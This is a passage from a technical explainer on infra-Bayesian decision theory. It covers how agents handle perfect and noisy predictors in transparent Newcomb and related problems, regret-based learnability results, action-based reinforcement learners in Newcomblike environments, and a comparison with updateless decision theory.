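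The same reasoning applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is a perfect predictor finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. The adversary can hard-code a refusal to pay. The driver then leaves the traveller in the desert, and the traveller never has a chance to prove the prediction wrong by paying.

The rule doesn't cover counterfactual mugging, in which the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do. Because it distinguishes good situations from bad ones, the rule is closer to Gelb's condition than to the one Appel and Kosoy published alongside it.

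### Whether predictors ought to meet the condition

Transparent Newcomb is fair by Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard, which therefore gives no grounds for rejecting the problem in response to the failure. Yudkowsky regards a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's decisions and not on how it reaches them. His paper on timeless decision theory discusses an agent that chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward only such agents, but this wouldn't make alphabetical order a rational basis for choice. In Transparent Newcomb, Omega rewards everyone who would one-box on a full box, whatever their reasons.

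Kosoy has proposed adding pseudocausality to the standard. The argument is that a learning agent must abandon a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, but some problems that aren't pseudocausal require it to keep acting as if the hypothesis were true. For example, in a simplified version of one of Kosoy's cases, Omega fills a closed box if and only if the agent would one-box after seeing a green light, but the light is always red. The best policy is to one-box on green and two-box on red. An agent that saw green, however, would learn that its description of the problem was wrong, and would have no reason left to believe that one-boxing is better. Kosoy calls an agent that one-boxes anyway "too updateless".

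This argument is persuasive for the green light but less so for the full box. A full box is impossible only for agents that would two-box on seeing it. An agent that would one-box on a full box sees one in every episode, and nothing it observes counts against its hypothesis.

One critic replied to Kosoy that a good learning agent should solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem exists but didn't state one. Any such theorem would have to specify what the agent can observe about itself. An agent that adopted a new policy in each episode and recorded its choices could notice that the box was full whenever it had resolved to one-box on seeing a full box.

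Appel describes pseudocausality as a demand that predictors leave themselves open to refutation. That seems reasonable for a predictor that might be wrong, but a perfect Omega makes no wrong predictions to refute. The agent has to guard against mispredictions only because its set of environments leaves out the fact that Omega is always right, so the fault lies in the representation and not in Omega's behaviour.

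Some everyday predictors also violate the condition, or nearly do. A bank lends only to people it expects to repay, and those it turns away can't show that they would have repaid. Few people would call this an unfair test, and a theory of rational choice should explain why being someone who repays loans is an advantage. In practice banks make mistakes, and if they lend even rarely to people they expect to default, the condition holds again. Rejecting perfect predictors of this kind may therefore exclude few real cases.

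Kosoy allows that the right standard of fairness may be weaker than pseudocausality. The 2020 and 2021 versions are too strong because they exclude the empty-box problem, which the agent solves. Gelb's version avoids this, but it would make fairness depend on the agent's goals. The same Omega, following the same rule, would be fair to an agent that wanted money and unfair to one that wanted to avoid it. This dependence is strange for a standard of fairness, but natural for a condition under which a method of choosing will work.

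## Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

In transparent Newcomb, an agent can see value in getting the full box only if it rules out the environment in which Omega wrongly expects it to two-box and leaves Box B empty, giving it no chance to prove Omega wrong. Gelb, Appel and Kosoy have between them suggested several ways to rule this environment out. Some make Omega or the agent slightly unreliable, one extends the notion of probability, and one makes the agent's policy part of the state of the world.

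The examples below mostly compare two agents, a one-boxer and a two-boxer. Each would take both boxes if it saw that Box B was empty. If Box B was visibly full, the one-boxer would take only Box B and the two-boxer would still take both.

### Noise in the prediction

Gelb considers an Omega that always fills Box B for a one-boxer and fills it for a two-boxer with a small probability ε. An agent can now leave with $1,001,000, so this sum gets utility 1, while $1 million gets 0.999 and $1,000 gets 0.001. If ε is 0.01 and Omega predicts the agent's policy correctly, the one-boxer has an expected utility of 0.999 and the two-boxer 0.011.

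Suppose the adversary hard-codes the two-boxer's policy. In 99% of cases Box B is empty, and either agent leaves with $1,000. In the other 1% it is full. The two-boxer then takes $1,001,000 and the one-boxer contradicts the prediction, both of which count as 1. In a single episode, both agents therefore have a worst-case value of

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011.

Over two episodes, the tie breaks in the one-boxer's favour. The adversary's best choice is to hard-code two-boxing in both episodes, and the one-boxer then avoids a contradiction only if Box B is empty both times, which has probability 0.99² = 0.9801. A contradiction removes the mass of the whole history, so the remaining 0.0199 of probability counts as utility 1. The one-boxer's average utility per episode is 0.9801 × 0.001 + 0.0199 ≈ 0.021. The two-boxer never causes a contradiction, and its average stays at 0.011.

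In a longer series, the adversary can mispredict in some episodes and predict correctly in the rest. If it mispredicts the one-boxer in m of n episodes, a mass of 0.99^m remains, with an average loss of roughly m/n. More mispredictions raise the loss but reduce the remaining mass, so the adversary never gains by making more than about 100, which hardly matter in a long series. Gelb gives the values for one and two episodes and shows that the one-boxer's value approaches the optimum. The other rows follow from the same formula.

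| Episodes | Worst-case value, one-boxer | Worst-case value, two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.963 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.011 |

Beyond about 99,000 episodes, even one misprediction costs the adversary more than it gains, so it predicts the one-boxer correctly every time.

The improvement depends on a contradiction voiding the whole series of episodes. If a contradiction counted as 1 only for the episode where it occurred, and the next episode started afresh, the one-boxer would keep averaging 0.011.

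It also takes longer the more accurate Omega is. If ε is one in a million, the one-boxer is worth only 0.002 after 1,000 episodes, compared with 0.001 for the two-boxer. The kind of error matters too. If Omega's only mistake is to leave Box B empty for some one-boxers, the noise doesn't help, because an agent that Omega wrongly expects to two-box still never sees a full box.

### An agent that explores

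Appel and Kosoy describe a variant in which the noise comes from the agent. The agent forms an intention, but a biased coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. Omega predicts both the intention and the coin flip. If the coin will reverse the agent's action, Omega also reverses its decision about whether to fill Box B. A contradiction now occurs when the agent's *intention* differs from the one the hard-coded policy specifies.

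Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the one-boxer will intend to take both boxes whatever it sees. In most rounds Omega leaves Box B empty, and nothing refutes the prediction. In an exploration round Omega fills Box B, and the agent, seeing it full, intends to take only that box. The coin makes the agent take both, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction.

The refutation is possible because Omega's response to the coin puts a full box in front of the agent. If Omega ignored the coin, it would leave Box B empty in every round for an agent it expected to two-box, and random exploration would only vary what the agent did with an empty box.

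Appel and Kosoy used an infinite reward for contradictions, so any amount of exploration is enough to make the adversary predict correctly. If the reward is 1 instead, the one-boxer and the two-boxer tie in a single round, as they did with a noisy Omega.

Exploring also costs money. If the coin reverses 1% of actions, a correctly predicted one-boxer gets $1 million in 99% of rounds. In the remaining 1%, Omega empties the box, the agent intends to take both, and the coin makes it take only the empty one. This costs the agent an average of $10,000 a round. The agent also needs a reliable record of what it intended, since its actions no longer reveal this.

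### Contradictions worth more than 1

The one-boxer ties with the two-boxer in a single noisy episode because a 1% chance of something worth 1 can't make up for losing a million dollars. To make the adversary predict correctly, a contradiction would have to be worth some amount c with

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01c ≥ 0.999,

which puts c at about 99.8.

Appel's graded condition, x-pseudocausality, gives nearly the same figure without reference to the agent's goals. It compares the chance of refuting a wrong prediction with the difference the prediction makes to what happens. In noisy transparent Newcomb, the largest possible x is ε, so a utility of 1/ε for contradictions, here 100, is enough for any agent whose ordinary utilities lie between 0 and 1. More generally, Appel proved that if a belief function is x-pseudocausal and no ordinary outcome has a utility above x, then allowing the world to mispredict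 the agent does not change the worst-case value of any policy.

A problem can also come closer to satisfying the condition if predictions have less influence. In the problem of the employer and the lost wallet, x was 0.01, because the forecast decided which job was on offer and the applicant had a 1% chance of refuting it. Suppose the employer instead draws lots, and a favourable forecast raises the chance of the better job only from 50% to 50.5%. The chance of refutation is still 1%, but x rises to about 0.67, and contradictions worth 1.5 would be enough.

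Making contradictions more valuable also strengthens the agent's attraction to actions that its beliefs rule out. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% of the prior weight rules out an action, and every other hypothesis gives that action utility 0. If a contradiction is worth 1, the action is worth 0.01 and the agent ignores it. If a contradiction is worth 100, the action is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as the best ordinary outcome. An agent tuned to handle a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time can therefore take a disastrous action because of a hypothesis it considers 99% likely to be false.

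As Omega's error rate shrinks, the required value grows without limit, so no finite reward is large enough for a perfect Omega.

### Infinitely improbable contradictions

An infinite reward works for any error rate above zero, which suggests treating a perfect Omega as the limit of increasingly accurate ones. Appel and Kosoy tried this and found that the result depends on when one takes the limit.

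Suppose the agent knows only that ε is above 0 and at most 0.01. In some environments, Omega is hard-coded to predict, wrongly, that the one-boxer will two-box.

| Probability of a full box | Value to the one-boxer |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0 (the ordinary limit) | $1,000 |

Every environment in the sequence gives the one-boxer some chance of an infinite reward, but the limit gives it none. Mathematicians usually add such limits to a set so that minima exist. Here, adding the limit lets the adversary choose the environment that the noise was meant to remove.

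Appel and Kosoy also tried converting the noisy problems to a belief function first, discarding everything with a chance of a contradiction, and then taking the limit. In their version Omega errs in both directions, so a correctly predicted one-boxer finds Box B full with probability 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The bad environment doesn't reappear, because the mispredictions leading to it were removed before the limit was taken. But the resulting belief function is not pseudocausal, so no ordinary set of environments represents it.

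To get a set of environments that does, Appel and Kosoy replaced measures with *surmeasures*. A surmeasure is a measure that also labels every history ending in a contradiction as "possible" or "impossible". Histories with positive weight must be labelled "possible", while those with zero weight can have either label. If a zero-weight history is labelled "possible", its weight counts as an infinitesimal, written 0⁺. Even an infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward counts as infinitely good, so the adversary avoids it.

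They also changed the distance between measures, which determines what converges to what. Ordinarily, weights of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 on a history approach a weight of 0. Under the new definition, two surmeasures that differ on whether some contradiction is possible are always at least γ^t apart, where γ is below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history whose possibility they differ on. With γ = 0.9 and a contradiction after two steps, the distance can't fall below 0.81. The noisy environments therefore converge to an environment in which a full box has probability zero but remains possible, rather than to the one in which a contradiction is impossible.

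Appel and Kosoy proved that adding all the limits under this distance produces exactly the surmeasures. They also proved that any acausal belief function can be turned into a set of environments with infinitesimal chances and recovered exactly from that set. An agent can therefore treat a perfect predictor as part of an environment that responds only to the agent's actions.

The method requires an infinite reward, and the special rules that come with it, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward would never outweigh a million dollars. The label's meaning is also unclear. In the story, a perfect Omega never shows a full box to an agent it expects to two-box. Under the label, this could happen, though with probability zero, and the label serves only to stop the adversary from choosing an environment that the story already excludes.

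### Putting the policy into the state

Appel's 2021 reformulation deals with the problem more directly by defining each possible state of the world as a policy paired with a complete history that the policy could produce. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega then has four states.

| Policy on an empty box | Policy on a full box | History |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Box B full, agent takes it, $1,000,000 |
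| One-box | Two-box | Box B empty, agent takes it, $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | Box B full, agent takes it, $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Box B empty, agent takes both, $1,000 |

The agent starts completely uncertain about which row is true. To evaluate a policy, it conditions on having that policy, and this makes the other three rows contradictions. For the one-boxer, only the third row is left, so the adversary has to give it the million. The agent therefore assigns each policy its true value and plans to one-box when it sees a full box.

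If the states contained only the histories, the last row would remain for the one-boxer, because the one-boxer also takes both boxes on seeing Box B empty. When the state also records the policy, that history belongs to an agent with a different policy.

Aryal and colleagues built their program along these lines. At every step it compares a finite list of candidate policies, then passes the best one and an action sampled from it to the environment. They report optimal behaviour in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and a coordination game. They did not test the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees what is in the boxes before it chooses.

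The preference for improbable choices is especially strong when an agent conditions on one policy out of thousands. With a single probability distribution over its policies, the agent would prefer a policy with utility 0 and probability 0.00001 to one with utility 0.8 and probability 0.0001. The set therefore needs, for each policy, a distribution in which the agent follows that policy with certainty. Transparent Newcomb requires four such distributions, and the problem with three flashes of light requires 16,384.

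### Choosing against several predictors

In 2020 Appel and Kosoy proved that acausal belief functions can represent almost any dependence on the policy. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments that meets a continuity condition. They showed how to construct from S a belief function Θ such that, for every utility function, the policies with the highest worst-case value under Θ are exactly those that maximise

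the minimum, over environments e in S, of the expected utility of π in e.

If S has only one member, the minimum has no effect, and the agent makes the updateless choice by picking the policy with the highest expected utility in that environment. S can contain environments with a noisy predictor and environments that don't depend on the policy at all.

For each policy, the construction collects the distributions over histories that the members of S would produce. It then adds whatever else the definition of a belief function requires, such as mixtures and limits, and rescales. The additions don't change the worst case, and the rescaling is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Most of the work is checking that the result meets the technical conditions for updating, so that the agent can revise its beliefs and still follow its plan.

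When an agent must consider more than one environment, the best policy overall may differ from the best policy for each environment alone. Suppose an agent knows that Omega is a perfect predictor but doesn't know whether Omega fills Box B based on what the agent would do if it saw the box full (the full-box rule) or empty (the empty-box rule).

| On an empty box | On a full box | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Worst case |
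|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes whatever it sees. This gives up the chance of an extra $1,000 under the empty-box rule but guarantees the million under both rules.

The theorem is a modest result, because S already specifies how every environment would respond to every policy and the agent only has to compare the results. Appel and Kosoy make the same point about their treatment of the standard problems, which assumes that the agent begins with the right model. They are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a model.

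### How far ahead a predictor may look

The continuity condition limits how much a policy's distant future can affect the present. For any positive tolerance, there must be a round N such that if two policies agree up to round N, the probabilities they face now differ by no more than the tolerance. The same N must work for every environment in S.

This is why, in repeated Newcomb's problem, Omega may look 100 rounds ahead but may not require the agent to one-box forever. With a 100-round lookahead, changing what the agent does in round one million changes nothing before round 999,900. But if Omega requires one-boxing forever, an agent that one-boxes for a million rounds and then two-boxes once finds the box empty in the first round.

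Omega may even inspect the whole policy, if later rounds affect its decision less. For example, it could fill the box with probability 1 − 2^(−k), where k is the first round in which the agent would two-box. The probabilities for two policies that agree for the first ten rounds then differ by less than 0.001.

Without such a limit there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega fills Box B in every round if the agent will ever walk away from both boxes, and never fills it otherwise. The agent discounts each round to 0.9 of the one before. It loses about 0.1 of the total value available if it walks away in round 1, but only about 0.0006 if it does so in round 50. The agent always does better by putting off walking away for another round, but if it puts it off forever, it never gets the million.

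A finite set of environments meets the condition whenever each of its members does, but an infinite set may not. For example, an infinite set could contain an environment where Omega looks one round ahead, another where it looks two rounds ahead, and so on. Each environment meets the condition alone, but the set violates it because, for any N, some environment has an Omega that looks more than N rounds ahead.

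Appel and Kosoy consider the restriction natural. In effect, it requires that an agent be able to learn how its environment responds to its policy by committing itself for a limited time. The restriction excludes few problems of interest, and it allows the transparent-box problem with a perfect Omega, which ends after one choice.

### Conditioning on a policy and acting through actions

An agent that affects the world only through its actions can rule out a history only by being disposed to act differently at some point in it. An agent that conditions on its policy can also rule out a history through what it would do in situations that never occur in it. Appel describes the policy, on this second view, as a mathematical fact that was always true and that things in the environment can observe.

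The two kinds of agent have different beliefs even when they choose the same policy. Suppose that before seeing the boxes, the one-boxer can pay $400,000 for insurance that pays out $500,000 if Box B is empty, and that Omega ignores the purchase. An agent that influences the world only through its actions has to allow for an empty box, so it buys the insurance, which raises its guaranteed payoff from $1,000 to $101,000. An agent that conditions on its policy is certain that Box B will be full, so it doesn't buy. Because Omega predicts perfectly, the box is full in both cases and the insured agent has wasted $400,000.

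Here the agent that conditions on its policy is right, because the problem is defined so that Omega responds to the policy. Noise and exploration can make the other agent one-box, but only by changing the problem so that Omega's prediction is sometimes visibly wrong. Recording the policy in the state is the simpler of the repairs that keep Omega perfect, because it requires neither infinite rewards nor infinitesimal probabilities.

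It does require deciding what a policy includes. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if and only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B. The agent is not allowed to randomise. An updateless agent one-boxes, but an agent that is certain to press A may doubt that there is any fact about what it would do after pressing B.

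Kosoy raised the case while discussing infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory in which an agent's beliefs also cover which computations the physical world is running. According to Kosoy, such an agent would one-box in repeated transparent Newcomb, even under the full-box rule. With the two buttons, it might two-box because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

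Earlier definitions of a policy differ on this point. Gelb's policies take only observations as input, so a policy that presses A contains no separate instruction for what to do after pressing B. Appel's 2021 policies also take past actions as input, so they do contain such an instruction. An agent that conditions on a policy of Appel's kind can therefore satisfy Omega's rule and one-box.

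## Learning to act well in repeated problems

An agent that starts without the right model of a predictor has to learn one by encountering the predictor repeatedly. Learning theorists measure the agent's success by regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best one available.

### Regret against a hypothesis

In an ordinary environment, a policy's regret is the highest expected utility that any policy could get there, minus the expected utility that this policy gets. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may give a policy many expected utilities, so Appel and Kosoy use worst-case values instead. The regret of a policy π against a hypothesis Θ is

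R(π, Θ) = (the largest V(π′) for any policy π′) − V(π),

where both values come from Θ.

An experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows what this definition leaves out. In each round the agent plays one of two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows nothing about the mechanism that sets these probabilities, which may change every round and may even work against the agent. Machine 2 guarantees an average of 0.4 and machine 1 guarantees 0.3, so always playing machine 1 has a regret of 0.1 and always playing machine 2 has none.

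Suppose, however, that machine 1 pays out 70% of the time and machine 2 only 40%. The agent keeps playing machine 2 however much evidence it sees, and loses 0.3 a round. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that the mechanism could be making machine 1 look attractive as bait. A Bayesian agent's result depends on its prior. If it is certain that machine 1 is better, it can lose as much as 0.5 a round, but with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities it would play machine 2, like the infra-Bayesian agent.

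An agent with zero regret against a hypothesis therefore gets all the reward the hypothesis guarantees, but it may still miss much of the extra reward available in its actual environment.

### What a patient agent can learn

Learning takes time, and an agent that cares mostly about the next few rounds may have no reason to spend them on experiments. Appel and Kosoy therefore study what happens as the agent becomes more patient. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, the agent's utility is

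U_γ = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, any fixed number of early rounds makes up a vanishing share of the total, so mistakes made while learning cost almost nothing unless their effects last.

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every hypothesis in the collection goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The same family has to work for every hypothesis because the agent doesn't know in advance which one is true.

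Some collections of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors in the first round. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent can never go back. If one hypothesis puts the good door on the left and another puts it on the right, every policy has a regret of nearly 1 against one of them. Learning theorists call such irreversible losses traps.

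In 2020 Appel and Kosoy proved that if a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent can learn it by choosing, for each discount factor γ, the best policy for a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. The same result holds for ordinary Bayesian agents in ordinary environments.

The result follows from the way an infra-Bayesian agent averages the worst-case values of separate hypotheses. Because the collection is learnable, the average regret of some family of policies goes to zero. The best policies for the prior have an average regret at least as low. Regret is never negative, so the regret against a single hypothesis can't exceed the average divided by that hypothesis's prior weight. If the average regret is 0.001 and a hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, the regret against it is at most 0.02. The guarantee is therefore weaker for hypotheses the agent considers improbable, and they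 may take much longer to learn.

The true environment doesn't have to be in the collection, as long as some hypothesis there describes it correctly, even if incompletely. Several hypotheses can be correct at once. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. One hypothesis is that every second bit is 0, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5. Another is that, in addition, half of the remaining bits are 1, in known positions, which guarantees 0.75. If both are true and the agent learns the collection, its average reward is at least 0.75 in the limit.

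Kosoy suggests constructing a prior over partial descriptions from a prior over complete ones. The original prior favours simple descriptions but is far too large to compute with, so one replaces each complete description with a manageable partial one that is true of it. This explains why an agent might have probabilities for its hypotheses but not for the possibilities within each.

### From the constructed model to the original problem

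Low regret against a model of a predictor is useful only if the model's best policies are also best in the original problem. This condition can fail in transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega and the full-box rule. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret in the model with hard-coded policies, but it gets $1,000 each time instead of $1 million.

Gelb's 2025 theorem gives a condition that rules this out. It applies to pseudocausal problems in Gelb's sense, meaning that if the world wrongly predicts a worse policy, an agent following a certain optimal policy has some chance of refuting it. The agent faces an endless series of episodes, and the adversary may hard-code a different policy in each. Let u* be the highest expected utility per episode in the original problem. According to the theorem:

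- As γ approaches 1, the highest worst-case value in the constructed model approaches u*.
- If a family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best value in the model as γ approaches 1, its true expected utility in the original problem also approaches u*.

The proof first shows that the best worst-case value is at most u*, because no policy has a worst-case value above its true expected utility.

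To find a lower limit, suppose the agent follows the optimal policy from the pseudocausality condition in every episode. The adversary gains from a misprediction only if the agent gets less than u* in that episode. Pseudocausality ensures that every such misprediction loses some probability mass to contradictions. Since there are finitely many policies to hard-code, the share of the mass that can survive a harmful misprediction has a maximum, α, which is below 1.

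If the adversary makes m harmful mispredictions, two things limit the damage:

- At most α^m of the mass survives, and the rest counts as utility 1. The agent's value is therefore at least 1 − α^m.
- Even if the m mispredicted episodes come first and are worth nothing, the agent averages at least u* in the episodes after them. Its value is therefore at least γ^m · u*.

The adversary would need many mispredictions to make the second limit low, but then little mass would remain and the first limit would be close to 1. With few mispredictions, the second limit approaches u* as γ approaches 1. The agent's value is at least the larger of the two limits, so the adversary cannot keep it below u* by any fixed amount.

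The second part of the theorem then follows, because a policy's true expected utility is at least its worst-case value in the model. If the worst-case value approaches u*, the true expected utility must too.

The problem of the employer and the lost wallet shows the difference that repetition makes. In a single episode, the agent skips the training course and gets only 0.2, although taking the course and returning any wallet found would be worth u* = 0.85. A harmful misprediction leaves 0.99 of the mass, so α = 0.99. The next table applies the two limits from Gelb's proof to this problem. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) episodes, and the third column gives the number of mispredictions that minimizes the agent's guarantee.

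| γ | Episodes the agent looks ahead | Harmful mispredictions | Guaranteed value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 61 | 0.460 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 135 | 0.743 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 179 | 0.835 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 187 | 0.848 |

Even an agent that looks only 100 episodes ahead takes the course, since 0.460 is well above 0.2. The number of mispredictions levels off as the series gets longer, so their share of the total shrinks.

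The theorem doesn't specify how patient an agent has to be. As with a noisy Omega, the rarer the chances to refute a misprediction, the more episodes the agent needs, so no single γ is enough for all pseudocausal problems.

Gelb's theorem covers only repetitions of the same problem, so it also doesn't help an applicant who will apply for only one job. An agent with a correct model can already act well in a single episode of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging, but it has to get that model from somewhere. A homeowner who receives one blackmail letter in a lifetime can't learn the blackmailer's rule from earlier letters and would have to work it out from experience with other predictors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

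Together, the 2020 and 2025 results show that if a learnable collection includes the model of a pseudocausal problem, a sufficiently patient agent with a suitable prior will do nearly as well as possible in that problem. The results don't determine which collections of predictors are learnable, or how quickly. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers known regret bounds for supra-MDPs, in which the agent can see the current state. These bounds don't apply directly to Gelb's models of predictors, because the state in those models contains a hard-coded policy that the agent cannot see.

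### Learners that evaluate actions

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a different kind of agent, which estimates the value of each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what such agents do when rewards also depend on the policy.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is and treat the car the same on both, so the trial may favour careful driving. If the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The trial compared the two actions correctly, but it could not show how people would respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

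The same thing happens in their version of Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the agent's randomisation will turn out, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. If the box is full, one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 15. If it is empty, one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 5.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Average from one-boxing, 10p | Average from two-boxing, 10p + 5 | Average for the policy, 5 + 5p |
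|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time. But an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time earns 5 more when it occasionally tries two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The reward for both actions then falls, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. If the agent settles on a policy, that policy is to two-box every time, for a reward of 5 instead of 10.

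Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. If an agent eventually chooses the actions with the highest estimated reward, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, then the policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one. Standard methods such as Q-learning satisfy the condition on estimates if the agent keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy.

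If the agent stops exploring, its estimates for the actions it no longer takes may stay wrong. Bell and colleagues show that it then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, meets this condition. An agent could therefore end up one-boxing, but only because it had stopped checking whether two-boxing paid more.

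A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the agent may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, where Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of its randomisation, the only such policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and explores less and less, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge.

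Agents often do better when their probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while survival is worth 10 in either city. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the agents reliably found it if they reduced the randomness in their choices slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes the agent's policy away from the only strongly ratifiable policy whenever it gets close, so the agent's policy almost surely never settles.

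These learners can solve some versions of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the predictor is accurate, the agent usually finds the opaque box empty when it tries taking both boxes, so it learns to take only one. Kosoy also accepts that classical learners succeed in the original problem when it is repeated, but points out that they fail in other repeated problems with predictors.

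An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the difficulty because it compares policies. In the table above, the policy of one-boxing is worth 10 and the policy of two-boxing is worth 5. However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Bell and colleagues describe algorithms that people already run, whereas the 2020 and 2025 theorems describe an agent that can find the best policy for its prior, however long that takes. Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum rather than a concrete algorithm.

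An agent can also evaluate whole policies without infra-Bayesianism. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on learning to predict expected reward as a function of the policy, which would in principle avoid the failures they found. They expect practical methods are more likely to extend existing action-based algorithms, because those are well developed and most real situations depend only partly on the agent's policy.

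### What the working agent has learned

Aryal and colleagues' program, published in May 2026, also compares whole policies. In its Newcomb experiment, it one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. By Bell and colleagues' theorem, an action-based learner that keeps exploring could settle only on two-boxing, whatever the predictor's accuracy, because two-boxing always yields 1 more for a given prediction. With a perfect predictor, it would then get 1 instead of the 10 it could get by one-boxing.

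The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent, which already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the agent could discover that a predictor was present or how accurate the predictor was.

The same program did have to learn in another experiment, which had no predictor. The agent had to find out which of two slot machines paid 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The better machine also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000 if the world was risky, but not if it was safe. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was better, but none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did assign a probability to the world being risky, and measured regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

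| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian rows are for agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to high regret. Each play of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such plays. The agent had learned which machine gave more reward but avoided it because it might be trapped.

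Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the guarantee does not rule out a constant loss per round, as with the machines that paid 0.7 and 0.4. They say some planned extensions are already under way, and they give priority to multi-step problems.

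## Comparison with causal, evidential, updateless and functional decision theory

The idea of choosing whole policies predates infra-Bayesianism. Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed what readers came to call updateless decision theory (UDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later published a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Agents following either theory one-box in Newcomb's problem and pay in counterfactual mugging, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

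### Updateless decision theory

Dai's agent is a program S that has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The universe is a larger program that calls S, possibly in several places. If a predictor inside the larger program runs S, or runs something that always gives the same output as S, the output of S also determines the prediction. S works out how the larger program would run under each possible output and returns the output with the best result.

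S doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates. In the simplest case it gives each a probability, and these probabilities never change. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that can run with the coin on heads or on tails. S's output on the input "heads" determines the payment in the first run and Omega's prediction in the second. S gives each run a weight of one half, even when its input is "heads", so it pays. S can ignore any candidate program that isn't affected by its output on the input it has received. In ordinary problems this has the same effect as Bayesian updating.

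Dai left one component of S unspecified because reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. Dai assumed that S had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would estimate the consequences of each output.

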